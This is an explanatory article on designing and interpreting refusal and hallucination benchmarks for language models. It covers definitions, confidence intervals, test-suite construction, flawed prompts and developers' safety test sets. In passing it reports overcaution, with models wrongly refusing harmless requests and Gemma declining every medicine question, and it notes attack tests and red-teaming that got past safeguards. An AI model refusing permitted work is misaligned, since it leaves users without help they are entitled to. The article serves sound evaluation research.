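# Designing refusal and hallucination benchmarks: controls, held-out sets and replication

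## What refusal and hallucination benchmarks measure

A refusal benchmark measures how often an AI system declines requests, using a fixed collection of prompts and a method of grading the replies. A hallucination benchmark works the same way but measures how often a system produces false statements or attributes claims to a source that does not support them. Almost all of these tests concern large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and vendors publish the resulting percentages as evidence of safety and reliability, and outside researchers compute their own. The collection of prompts is called the test set, and a test set for refusal is also called a suite.

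Both kinds of benchmark count events, and the definition of the event can move the percentage a good deal.

### Refusal, over-refusal and inability

Refusal here means declining to do what the prompt asks, whether the model declines or a filter blocks its reply. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the system should have answered, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

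Detecting a refusal requires reading the response, while detecting an over-refusal also requires a judgement about the request, on which people differ. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines these as two separate functions. The first takes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the user's messages and the model's output, and returns 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The second takes only the system prompt and the messages, and predicts whether a refusal should follow. The paper sets aside the normative question because the answer varies with culture, law and personal view. Even the first function relies on human judgement, since an output counts as a refusal once a chosen share of annotators label it as one.

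A model can decline a request because it cannot comply or because it should not. A model that says it has no access to a file is declining for the first reason, and one that won't write a threatening letter is declining for the second. Only the second is relevant to safety. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, accordingly defines a refusal as a response in which the model declines because of its safeguards. A model can also be unable to do a harmful task without saying so, and produce something useless when it tries. This is not a refusal, but a grader who looks only for dangerous content might score it the same way.

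A reply shows only the model's stated reason, which may not be the cause. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 results. Models sent a non-compliant message in 77% of cases, and a safety filter blocked the request in another 2%, which the researchers counted separately. Of the non-compliant messages, 70% gave ethical reasons, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules and only 1% cited inability. Confusion between refusal and inability is therefore rare on openly harmful prompts, but it could be much more common on prompts that require tools or recent news.

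Some replies announce a refusal and then deliver the content anyway. Li and colleagues classify a response by what it delivers, so they count such a reply as compliance. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) instead counts a response as a refusal if the assistant says anywhere that it cannot, will not or may not help, even if it then helps. It does not count a silent change of subject as a refusal. This rule suits a study of how models phrase refusals, but it would be the wrong one for a buyer worried about harmful output.

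The refusal rate for a single set of responses can range from about 30% to 47%, depending on which responses count as refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) ran 141 protein-design prompts, from benign to dual-use (open to misuse), on 19 models. Its graders labelled 52.8% of responses full compliance, 15.8% partial compliance, 1.1% indirect refusal (the reply deflects or answers a different task), 29.1% direct refusal and 1.3% non-responsive. Counting direct and indirect refusals gives a rate of 30.2%. Adding non-responsive replies raises it to 31.5%, and adding partial compliance as well raises it to 47.3%. The paper's methods section defines the headline figure as direct refusals plus non-responses, which would give 30.4%.

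### Hallucination, factual error and abstention

Hallucination here means a false statement presented as fact, or a false claim that a source supports a statement. Individual benchmarks often use narrower definitions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, limits the word to output that is inconsistent with material in the prompt (intrinsic hallucination) or with the training data (extrinsic hallucination). It treats errors about the world separately, under the term factuality.

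Bang and colleagues give two examples about the Summer Olympics. In the first, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 tells a user that the latest games took place in Tokyo in 2021. By late 2024 this is false, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In the second, a user supplies a document which states that the 2024 games took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris. They count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the games did take place in Paris.

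The same split applies to ordinary mistakes in a source. If a company's annual report misprints a revenue figure and a model's summary repeats it, the summary is faithful to the report but the figure is false. A benchmark that grades summaries against the supplied document will pass it, while one that grades statements against the world will fail it. Hallucination rates from these two kinds of benchmark measure different things, and neither corrects the other. The training-data definition is also hard to apply because few people outside a developer can inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models trained on it.

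A model abstains when it says it doesn't know the answer to a factual question instead of answering it. Abstention looks like refusal, and HalluLens calls it that, but the reason for it is missing knowledge rather than the nature of the request. Whether a model should abstain depends on the question. An ideal model would abstain on the HalluLens task that asks about things that don't exist, such as an invented bookstore in Hong Kong, but would answer the questions in another task, which are drawn from Wikipedia. A model that always abstained would never hallucinate but would be useless, so a hallucination rate means little without the abstention rate.

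### The parts of a benchmark

A published percentage depends on the prompts, the system tested, the grader and the rule that combines the grades. Changing any of these can change the percentage even if the model stays the same.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to describe the system they tested by recording the model version, the provider that serves it, the prompt templates, whether safeguards were on or off, and the sampling settings. Sampling settings, such as temperature, control the randomness in a model's choice of words, and higher temperatures give more varied replies. Even at temperature zero, replies still vary somewhat, for example because of how a provider batches requests. Different providers may also serve versions of the same model with materially different abilities. The network's guidance does not cover refusal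 testing, but these items apply equally to it.

Weidener and colleagues measured how much the system prompt alone affects refusal rates by testing four alternative wordings on 36 of their prompts with five models. Refusal rates varied across wordings by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. A content filter outside the models probably explains the difference. On a separate set of 15 prompts that any system should refuse, every refusal from an Anthropic model was a block by a content filter. The researchers interpret their Anthropic results as describing the model together with the provider's software around it. A customer who reaches the same model by another route might see a different rate.

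A grader (a person, rule or model) labels each response, sometimes wrongly, and a combining rule turns the labels into one number. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines attack success rates, the share of harmful goals for which a grader judged that a response complied, under a stated number of attempts. In one published comparison, researchers gave one method 392 responses per goal and scored the most promising of them, but gave the rival method only one response. If a prompt draws a harmful reply once in a hundred tries, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. A system that refuses the prompt 99% of the time would therefore usually count as safe on it if one response is scored, but almost certainly as broken if the most promising of 392 are scored.

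### Three readings of one percentage

Suppose a vendor runs 1,000 harmful prompts once each through System A, counts 990 refusals, and writes that System A "refuses 99% of harmful requests". Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims, and the vendor's sentence could be any of the three.

Taken only as a description, a vendor's 99% refusal rate means that one grader labeled 990 responses "refusal" when the model was tested on a particular set of 1,000 prompts in one configuration. That description is accurate if the vendor counted correctly, but it is of little use because no customer will send those 1,000 prompts.

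A 99% refusal rate on a test set can be used to infer how often a model refuses harmful requests in general. The test result is then an estimate of the target rate, which is the rate over the whole population of prompts that the claim is about. "Harmful requests" might mean the requests that real users send, or every request that a determined attacker could devise, and each population has its own target rate. For attack testing, Chouldechova and colleagues propose that evaluators specify what counts as success, the distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Without a similar specification, it is unclear which target rate the 99% estimates.

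Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for tests of ability in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They separate accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions happened to be included in the test. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

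As an evaluation, the vendor's sentence means that System A is safe, or safer than System B. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. To conclude that the new drug is better, one must infer that the result holds for other patients and judge that three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. Both figures must also measure the same thing, so two-year survival on one drug could not be compared with three-year survival on the other. The measure used for System A is plainly incomplete, since a system that refused every prompt would score 100%. Fixing that requires deciding what "safe" should mean, which better statistics cannot do.

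### What chance alone allows

Statistics does help with the inference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from the supposition that the questions in a test are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Another draw would have given a somewhat different result, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For an observed share p̂ on n independent prompts with yes-or-no grades, it is

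SE = √( p̂ (1 − p̂) / n ).

A 95% confidence interval runs from p̂ − 1.96 × SE to p̂ + 1.96 × SE. If we drew many test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the target rate. For the vendor's 990 refusals in 1,000, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points and the interval runs from 98.4% to 99.6%.

If System B refused 980 of another 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 0.54 points, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The interval for the one-point lead would then run from about −0.1 to 2.1 points, which includes zero. Miller shows that running both systems on the same prompts and analysing the difference prompt by prompt usually narrows the interval, because the same prompts tend to be hard for different systems.

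The formula works badly for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%, where refusal rates tend to fall. With 99 refusals in 100 prompts, it gives an upper limit of about 101%. With 100 in 100, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true rates and found that nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. It recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100%. For 99 in 100, the Wilson interval is 94.6% to 99.8%.

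A test that finds no failures can still be used to estimate an upper bound on the true failure rate. If that rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the result, which is about 3/n unless n is very small.

| Prompts, with no failures | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
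|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |

A system that fails on one harmful request in 17 could still get a perfect score on 50 prompts. A tester would need a perfect score on about 300 prompts to support the claim that a system refuses at least 99% of harmful requests.

If a benchmark needs 300 prompts, all 300 have to be different. In Weidener and colleagues' study, seven models refused in all 75 trials of prompts that any system ought to refuse, and the paper gives a Wilson interval of 95.1% to 100%. But those trials were 15 prompts run five times each. If a model always responds the same way to repeats of a prompt, there are only 15 independent observations, and the lower limit falls to about 80%. Groups of similar prompts cause a milder version of the same problem. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that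 the standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for the grouping.

These formulas account only for chance. They assume that the prompts are a suitable sample of the population the claim is about and that the grades are correct. But people usually write or collect test prompts, and their choices may be biased. Suppose a fifth of real harmful requests are in languages missing from the test set, and a system fails on 10% of those requests and 1% of the rest. Its true failure rate is 2.8%, but adding more prompts in the languages already tested will tend to bring the test's estimate closer to 1%.

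## How refusal test suites are built

Whoever builds a refusal suite decides which harms count, writes or collects requests for each one, and throws out those that seem unsuitable. The resulting prompts are almost never a random sample of real requests, and each of these choices affects what the final percentage describes.

### From a list of harms to a set of prompts

Builders of refusal test suites usually start with a list of harms, and many take it from the rules that AI companies publish for their users. In a study comparing methods of attacking models, Chu and colleagues drew 16 categories from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft and wrote ten prompts for each category.

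Developers prohibit different things. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that no definition of harm is valid everywhere, and that suites for comparing models should keep to content that most or all developers consider harmful. They criticise AdvBench, a widely used set from 2023, for including questions about drug-related conduct that is illegal only in some jurisdictions. A developer that allows such questions would score lower for following its own policy. But a shared list leaves out the subjects on which developers made different choices, and a buyer may want to compare exactly those.

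Policies also change. OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since Chu and colleagues published their study, and Chouldechova and colleagues had to work from the version that was probably in force at the time. A suite should therefore name the policy it tests and give the policy's date.

Builders then need requests for each category. They can have people write them, generate them with a language model, or take them from real conversations. Beyer and colleagues suggest searching WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, for harmful requests and for harmless ones that the model wrongly refused. They find that the prompts in common hand-built sets are short, repetitive, almost all in English, and rarely longer than a single message.

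Longer conversations are harder to write in advance because the user's second message depends on the model's first reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety document published with the model in July, describes one solution. Policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. This makes long tests easy to produce, though a simulated user's messages may be less varied than those of real people.

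Builders then vary the wording and language. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) rewrites each of its 440 base prompts in 20 ways, which adds 8,800 prompts. Some versions change the language or style, for example by adding slang or misspellings, and others imitate attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The variations show how sensitive a model is to phrasing, but they are not independent observations because each set of 20 comes from the same base prompt.

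Translating a test suite matters because safety training in one language may not carry over to another, but it is laborious. Beyer and colleagues point out that the builders need to speak each language and that the models that grade replies were trained mostly on English data.

Builders should remove duplicate prompts before writing variations. Exact copies are easy to find, but to find near-copies, builders have to compare meaning, either by hand or with a model that scores the similarity of each pair. If 30 of the 100 prompts in a suite are rewordings of the same request, how a model handles that request can change its score by 30 points.

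### Checking that the prompts are harmful

Finally, someone has to check that answering each prompt would breach the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts because models complied with so many of them without any attack. The share of prompts that succeeded as written, on the first attempt, ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, both small, downloadable models. In some categories, including adult content, it reached 0.8 to 0.94.

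Figures like these could mean either that the models are very unsafe or that the prompts are not harmful. Three of the adult-content prompts are about tips for using dating apps, how paid adult websites charge their members, and how adult performers manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that answering them would not violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading.

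They then checked the ten prompts on political activities one at a time. OpenAI's policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including generating campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. They judged that complying would be a clear violation for one prompt, borderline for seven, and clearly not a violation for two.

Most of the problems came from the phrase "can you". Asking whether a model can write campaign scripts may be a request for scripts or a question about the model's abilities, and truthfully answering yes to that question breaks no rule. Another prompt, about tailoring campaign material to demographic groups, omits the word "political", and Llama 3 responded as if it were about marketing. Its responses to the two prompts that were clearly not violations were requests for more information.

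Llama 3 refused only one of the ten prompts, the one clear violation. A grader that counted the other nine replies as successful attacks would report a 90% success rate in this category, even though the model had refused the only prompt it clearly should have refused. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on political activities, despite OpenAI's prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

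This is a failure of content validity, which means that the items in a test do not represent what the test claims to measure. Its effect on a score can be large. If h is the share of prompts that are really harmful, then

observed compliance = h × (compliance on harmful prompts) + (1 − h) × (compliance on harmless prompts).

Suppose 30% of the 160 prompts are harmless and every model answers all of them. A model with an observed compliance rate of 0.31 then complied with (0.31 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 1.4%, of the harmful prompts, and a model with a rate of 0.52 complied with about 31%. The second model complied with harmful prompts about 22 times as often as the first, but its raw score is less than twice as high. Harmless prompts can also reverse a ranking, because a model that wrongly refuses questions about dating apps scores as safer.

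The share of harmless prompts is unknown. Chouldechova and colleagues gave individual verdicts only for the political category, which they chose because it looked doubtful, so clear violations may make up more than one in ten of the other 150 prompts. Their verdicts are also judgements about one company's policy, and other readers might move some prompts into or out of the borderline group. Even so, the dating-app prompts alone show that a suite can be published without this check.

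### Public suites compared

The best-known public suites date from 2023 and 2024. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains requests that a responsible model should decline. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) was designed to standardise the testing of attacks, and its items are goals that an attacker tries to achieve.

| Suite | Size | Source of the requests | Category balance |
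|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | 939 prompts | Generated with GPT-4, then filtered | Five risk areas with 117 to 248 prompts each |
| HarmBench | 510 goals, 400 of them text only | Written to fit company policies | Copyright accounts for 100 of the 400 text goals |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 prompts, plus 20 variations of each | Earlier datasets and new prompts | 44 categories of 10 |
| Chu and colleagues | 160 prompts | Written to fit company policies | 16 categories of 10 |

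An overall rate is the average of the category rates, weighted by the number of prompts in each category. In HarmBench, a quarter of the text score depends on whether a model reproduces copyrighted works such as song lyrics. A weak model that never memorised these works will do well on this part without refusing anything.

Anthropic's results show how much one category can affect an overall score. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. A newly added category, illegal and controlled substances, explains almost all of the gap. If that category made up one in 16 prompts and the models did equally well on everything else, a difference of about 22 points between their scores in that category would produce the 1.4-point gap. Doubling the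 category's share would double the gap to 2.8 points, with no change in either model.

Making categories equal in size, as SORRY-Bench does, stops one subject from dominating but gives rare harms the same weight as common ones. To estimate how often a model fails in real use, an evaluator would have to weight each category by its share of real harmful requests, which usually only the developer can measure.

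A small category is also weak evidence by itself. A perfect score on ten prompts is consistent, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 26%. Comparing categories is even riskier. Chouldechova and colleagues note that builders rarely match difficulty across subjects, so a model's test on adult content may be much easier than its test on hate speech. Anthropic similarly warns against comparing its multi-turn scores across risk areas, because it grades each area with a separate rubric.

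Do-Not-Answer now works mainly as a minimum check, since a good score is expected and only a poor one would be alarming. The best model in the original study gave harmful responses to fewer than 1% of the prompts, so even in 2023 there was little room to distinguish the safest systems. HarmBench remains useful as a list of goals for attack tests if the evaluator reports the number of attempts. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) shows why attack tests still distinguish between models. All the models it covers had strong results on standard benchmarks but did much worse under adversarial testing.

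SORRY-Bench still separates models partly because it includes subjects on which developers disagree, such as medical and legal advice. In the original tests, some models complied with fewer than 10% of its prompts and others with more than half. This spread reflects differences both in developers' policies and in how reliably models follow them. All three suites have been public for more than two years, so newer models may have trained on them.

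More recent public suites tend to be either larger, like AILuminate from the industry consortium MLCommons, or narrower, like the 141 protein-design prompts of Weidener and colleagues. The refusal rate on those prompts is about 30%, which still leaves plenty of room to measure change, although only within one field.

### Small and inconsistent datasets

Beyer and colleagues argue that public safety datasets are too small for the comparisons researchers make with them. Most contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Beyer and colleagues also calculate that some key results from a well-funded study at OpenAI would have been inconclusive if the company had relied on public datasets alone.

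Researchers often shrink the sets further. Beyer and colleagues list studies that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts from larger collections, frequently without recording which ones or why. Some researchers wanted harder examples, some removed poor prompts, and some lacked computing power. Results reported under the same dataset name can therefore come from different prompts.

There are good practical reasons to keep tests small. Beyer and colleagues cite one attack method that needs up to 60 replies from the target model for each prompt, plus as many from an attacking model and a grader, and some methods need far more. They accept that academic groups often lack the resources to run a full dataset and that noisy results can still show that an idea works. A handful of prompts is also enough to prove that a failure exists. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism because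 a tester looking for unknown problems doesn't need to estimate a rate.

Beyer and colleagues reply that small custom samples only shift work to the next group, which has to rerun every earlier method on its own prompts to make a fair comparison. They propose that each dataset include a small fixed subset for people who cannot run all of it. This would solve the inconsistency with little effort, though results from the subset would be no more precise than those from any other sample of its size. They see little excuse for small samples when testing over-refusal, since each prompt needs only one reply.

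They are right that larger datasets reduce chance error. But writing 1,600 prompts of the same quality, instead of 160, would not otherwise have improved Chu and colleagues' test. With a fixed budget, carefully checking 300 prompts is probably more useful than collecting 3,000 unchecked ones.

### What developers run now

Developers have far larger private test sets. Anthropic tests its models on a fixed set of harmful requests and a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Both sets cover the same 16 areas of its usage policy, in English and six other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. For the harmful set, Anthropic reports the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm, so a safe redirection counts as a success even if the model doesn't refuse.

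| Claude Opus 5 | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |

Other companies build Claude into their software through the API, while Claude.ai is Anthropic's own chatbot. The chatbot's system prompt contains safety instructions, which probably explain most of the difference. Harmful responses fell by more than half, while over-refusals rose about fivefold from a very low level. But the settings were not identical, because the API figures include runs with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off. Neither row includes the monitoring that Anthropic adds in real use.

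Anthropic gives the 96.34% with a margin of ±0.16 points. That margin implies about 14,000 independent responses if it is one standard error, or about 53,000 if it is a 95% interval. The number of distinct requests could be much smaller because of translations and repeated runs.

Even large fixed test sets become less useful as models improve. Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to all the harmful single-message requests about child safety, and Anthropic describes that test as saturated, meaning that scores have reached the ceiling. The test does not reveal the model's weakness in longer conversations on the same subject, where Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout in only 86% of cases on the API.

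Developers respond by replacing or extending their sets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder safeguard tests in February, and by June Anthropic had revised its test conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. These updates keep the tests useful, but scores from different versions can't be compared directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a slightly lower harmless rate than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. That comparison is valid only if both models faced the same version of the test. Anthropic therefore includes updated scores for older models in its tables.

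OpenAI has moved further toward hard cases. Its *evaluations hub*, a web page of safety results, listed a standard set and a challenging set, both scored for unsafe output and for compliance with harmless requests. It also listed attack prompts from human red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) instead reports Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI based on difficult examples from real use after the standard sets became relatively saturated. The *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model also mentions challenging requests from adversarial human red-teaming.

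Red-teamers find problems that a fixed list of prompts would miss, but their work does not directly produce a failure rate. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyber misuse. The testers spent about 74 hours, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy permitted the individual requests in all 11. The testers chose each request based on earlier replies, so dividing 11 by 6,500 (0.17%) does not give the chance that a harmful request succeeds. A developer can add the successful prompts that red-teamers find to a fixed set and run it on every later model. OpenAI does this with attacks from previous testing periods.

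### Why past failures do not give an average failure rate

OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". It warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Choosing cases this way also distorts comparisons between models.

Suppose an old model handles a million sensitive conversations and fails in 10,000 of them, or 1%. Its developer builds a benchmark by sampling from those failures, and a new model fails on half of the benchmark. The new model's overall failure rate also depends on the 990,000 conversations that the old model handled well, none of which are in the benchmark. If the new model fails in 0.1% of those, its overall failure rate is about 0.6%, which is better than the old model's 1%. If it fails in 0.6% of them, its overall failure rate is about 1.1%, which is worse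 than the old model's even though the new model fixed half of the known failures.

Chance adds a further distortion because a model may fail on a prompt once and succeed the next time. In an extreme case, the old model has the same 1% chance of failing in every conversation. Rerunning it on its own past failures would produce errors about 1% of the time, down from 100%, which would look like a hundredfold improvement even though the model hadn't changed. Developers can remove this distortion by running the old and new models afresh on the same prompts, but the first distortion remains.

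A test set built from models' failures is biased against those models. OpenAI reports that on a separate set of attack prompts, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than GPT-6 Astra. It says this was expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which tests whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on. The comparison with the older models is still unfair, because the prompts targeted them. A competitor's model could have the same advantage as Astra.

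A set of past failures is good for checking whether known problems have gone away, but to estimate an average, a developer has to sample conversations without regard to how they turned out. Anthropic came closer to this kind of sampling when it tested how often the safeguards on Fable 5.1 block legitimate security work. It sampled general cyber-related traffic from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Errors by that model would affect the result, but nobody had chosen the sessions because something went wrong in them.

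For a related test on finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. The probes are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. The test set excluded any relevant conversations that the probes missed, so the result provides little evidence about how the safeguards treat them.

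## How hallucination test sets are built

Like a refusal suite, a hallucination test needs prompts, but it also needs a reference for judging whether a reply is false. The reference can be an answer that someone looked up, a document in the prompt, an encyclopedia, or the knowledge that the thing asked about doesn't exist. The reference determines which false statements the test can detect.

### Five designs

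In the simplest design, each question asks for one fact, and the model must answer from memory, without documents or a search tool. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) of OpenAI used this design for SimpleQA, which they introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question has a single short answer, which makes grading easy and fairly reliable. Such questions test what a model knows and whether it admits ignorance, but they don't measure how often it makes things up in longer writing. Wei and colleagues treat the link between the two as an open question.

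Another kind of test gives the model a document and checks its reply against it. The company Vectara runs a leaderboard on which models summarise news articles and a specially trained model looks for statements that don't match the article. Bang and colleagues report that by December 2024 many leading models had error rates below 5% on it. FaithEval, a set of about 4,900 problems, is harder because its documents lack the answer, contradict each other or contradict common knowledge. Models often fell back on common knowledge instead of following the document. These tests can catch misreading and unsupported additions, but not errors in the document itself.

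False-premise questions assume something untrue to test whether the model corrects it. TruthfulQA, a widely cited benchmark from 2022, includes a question about what visionaries in California took to get all their ideas. A Llama 3.1 model replied that the question probably referred to a stereotype about LSD. Bang and colleagues consider this reasonable, but it was marked wrong because the expected answer was that the ideas came from different sources. They estimate that the scoring method may have wrongly failed the model on more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the set. Some reference answers also go out of date. TruthfulQA's answer that recreational cannabis is illegal throughout Asia was wrong while cannabis was decriminalised in Thailand. A set containing only false-premise questions can't distinguish a model that notices mistakes from one that objects to every question.

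Questions about invented things avoid most disputes over the right answer, because there are no facts about them to dispute. For HalluLens, Bang and colleagues recombined parts of real animal, plant, bacteria and medicine names and checked databases to make sure the new names didn't exist. They also had language models invent businesses, events and products, and checked those names with a search engine. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 11% of the recombined names as real, while Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, accepted 95%. But a model can also do well for the wrong reason. Google's Gemma models declined every question about an invented medicine because they decline questions about real medicines too.

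Finally, a test can ask for a long answer and check it claim by claim. In HalluLens, a language model splits the answer into claims, a search step finds related Wikipedia passages, and a model judges whether the passages support each claim. For example, one sentence about the Japanese Empress's flag yields three claims, about the flag's chrysanthemum design, white background and square shape. This method can find a single false detail in a mostly correct paragraph. However, a true claim counts as unsupported if the search step misses the right passage. A model could also score well by writing very little, so Bang and colleagues separately measure how many supported claims each answer contains.

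Results from one design don't predict results from another. Bang and colleagues report figures for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on four of the five:

| Design | What counts as an error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions from memory | Wrong answers, as a share of questions attempted | 45% | 27% |
| Summary of a news article | Summaries that don't match the article | 1.5% | 3.9% |
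| Invented things | Invented things treated as real | 42% | 7% |
| Long answers | Claims that Wikipedia doesn't support | 29% | 43% |

Llama did better on short questions and questions about invented things, and GPT-4o did better on summaries and long answers. Llama's lead on short questions comes partly from declining 57% of them, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. It probably answered the ones it was most likely to get right. Google's FACTS suite shows a similar split among newer models. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, found that Gemini 3 Pro was 13 points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory but 5 points less accurate when answering from a document.

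### SimpleQA and its repair

Human annotators wrote SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Each question had to have one answer that would not change over time, and the annotator had to link to a source. The annotator then looked at replies from four OpenAI models and had to write a different question if all four were right. The four models were versions of GPT-4 for most of the project, but Wei and colleagues replaced one with GPT-3.5 towards the end, which let some easier questions through. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

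A third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions to help estimate how many reference answers were still wrong. An automatic grader marked 56 of the replies as incorrect. Inspection showed that 15 of these were grader errors and 13 were annotator mistakes. The other 28 questions, about 3% of the sample, had a real fault. Some were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed on the answer.

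The questions were hard for the models of the time. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and 61% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and 36% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest.

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that many SimpleQA questions were nearly the same. For example, 119 of them are about when different Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model that has learned one list of founding dates could gain almost three points. Other groups of similar questions are about Indian vehicle registration codes or the episodes in which South Park characters did certain things. They suspect that the annotators' incentives were the cause, since an annotator who had found one kind of question that GPT-4 failed could save effort by writing more like it.

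They cut the set to 1,000 questions in stages and recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at each stage. The score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts 99% of the questions, so its score is close to plain accuracy.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
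| Remove similar questions | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions from websites that restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that the filter models all answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The same Gemini model's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as Haas and colleagues cleaned up the reference answers, because some of its earlier "errors" had been faults in the test. The old grading rules, for example, rejected a figure of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the reference answer was 2,111,578.

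They then removed 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly, to leave more room for future models to improve. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 55.6. If we treat the scores as plain percentages, the model had about 627 correct answers before this step and 556 after, so it must have answered nearly all of the 73 correctly. The final score is within a point of the original 55.1 only because two changes happened to cancel out, so the similarity doesn't mean that the original answers were sound.

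Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because of conflicting sources, far more than the 3% that Wei and colleagues had estimated to be faulty. Haas and colleagues may have applied a stricter standard, but selecting hard questions also raises the share of faulty ones, because when a reference answer is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 970 questions. It will be marked wrong on 194 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones. Keeping only those 224 questions raises the share of faulty ones from 3% to 13%. This probably happened to some extent in Haas and colleagues' set, because at earlier stages, when choosing which of several questions to keep, they had favoured those that the three filter models got wrong.

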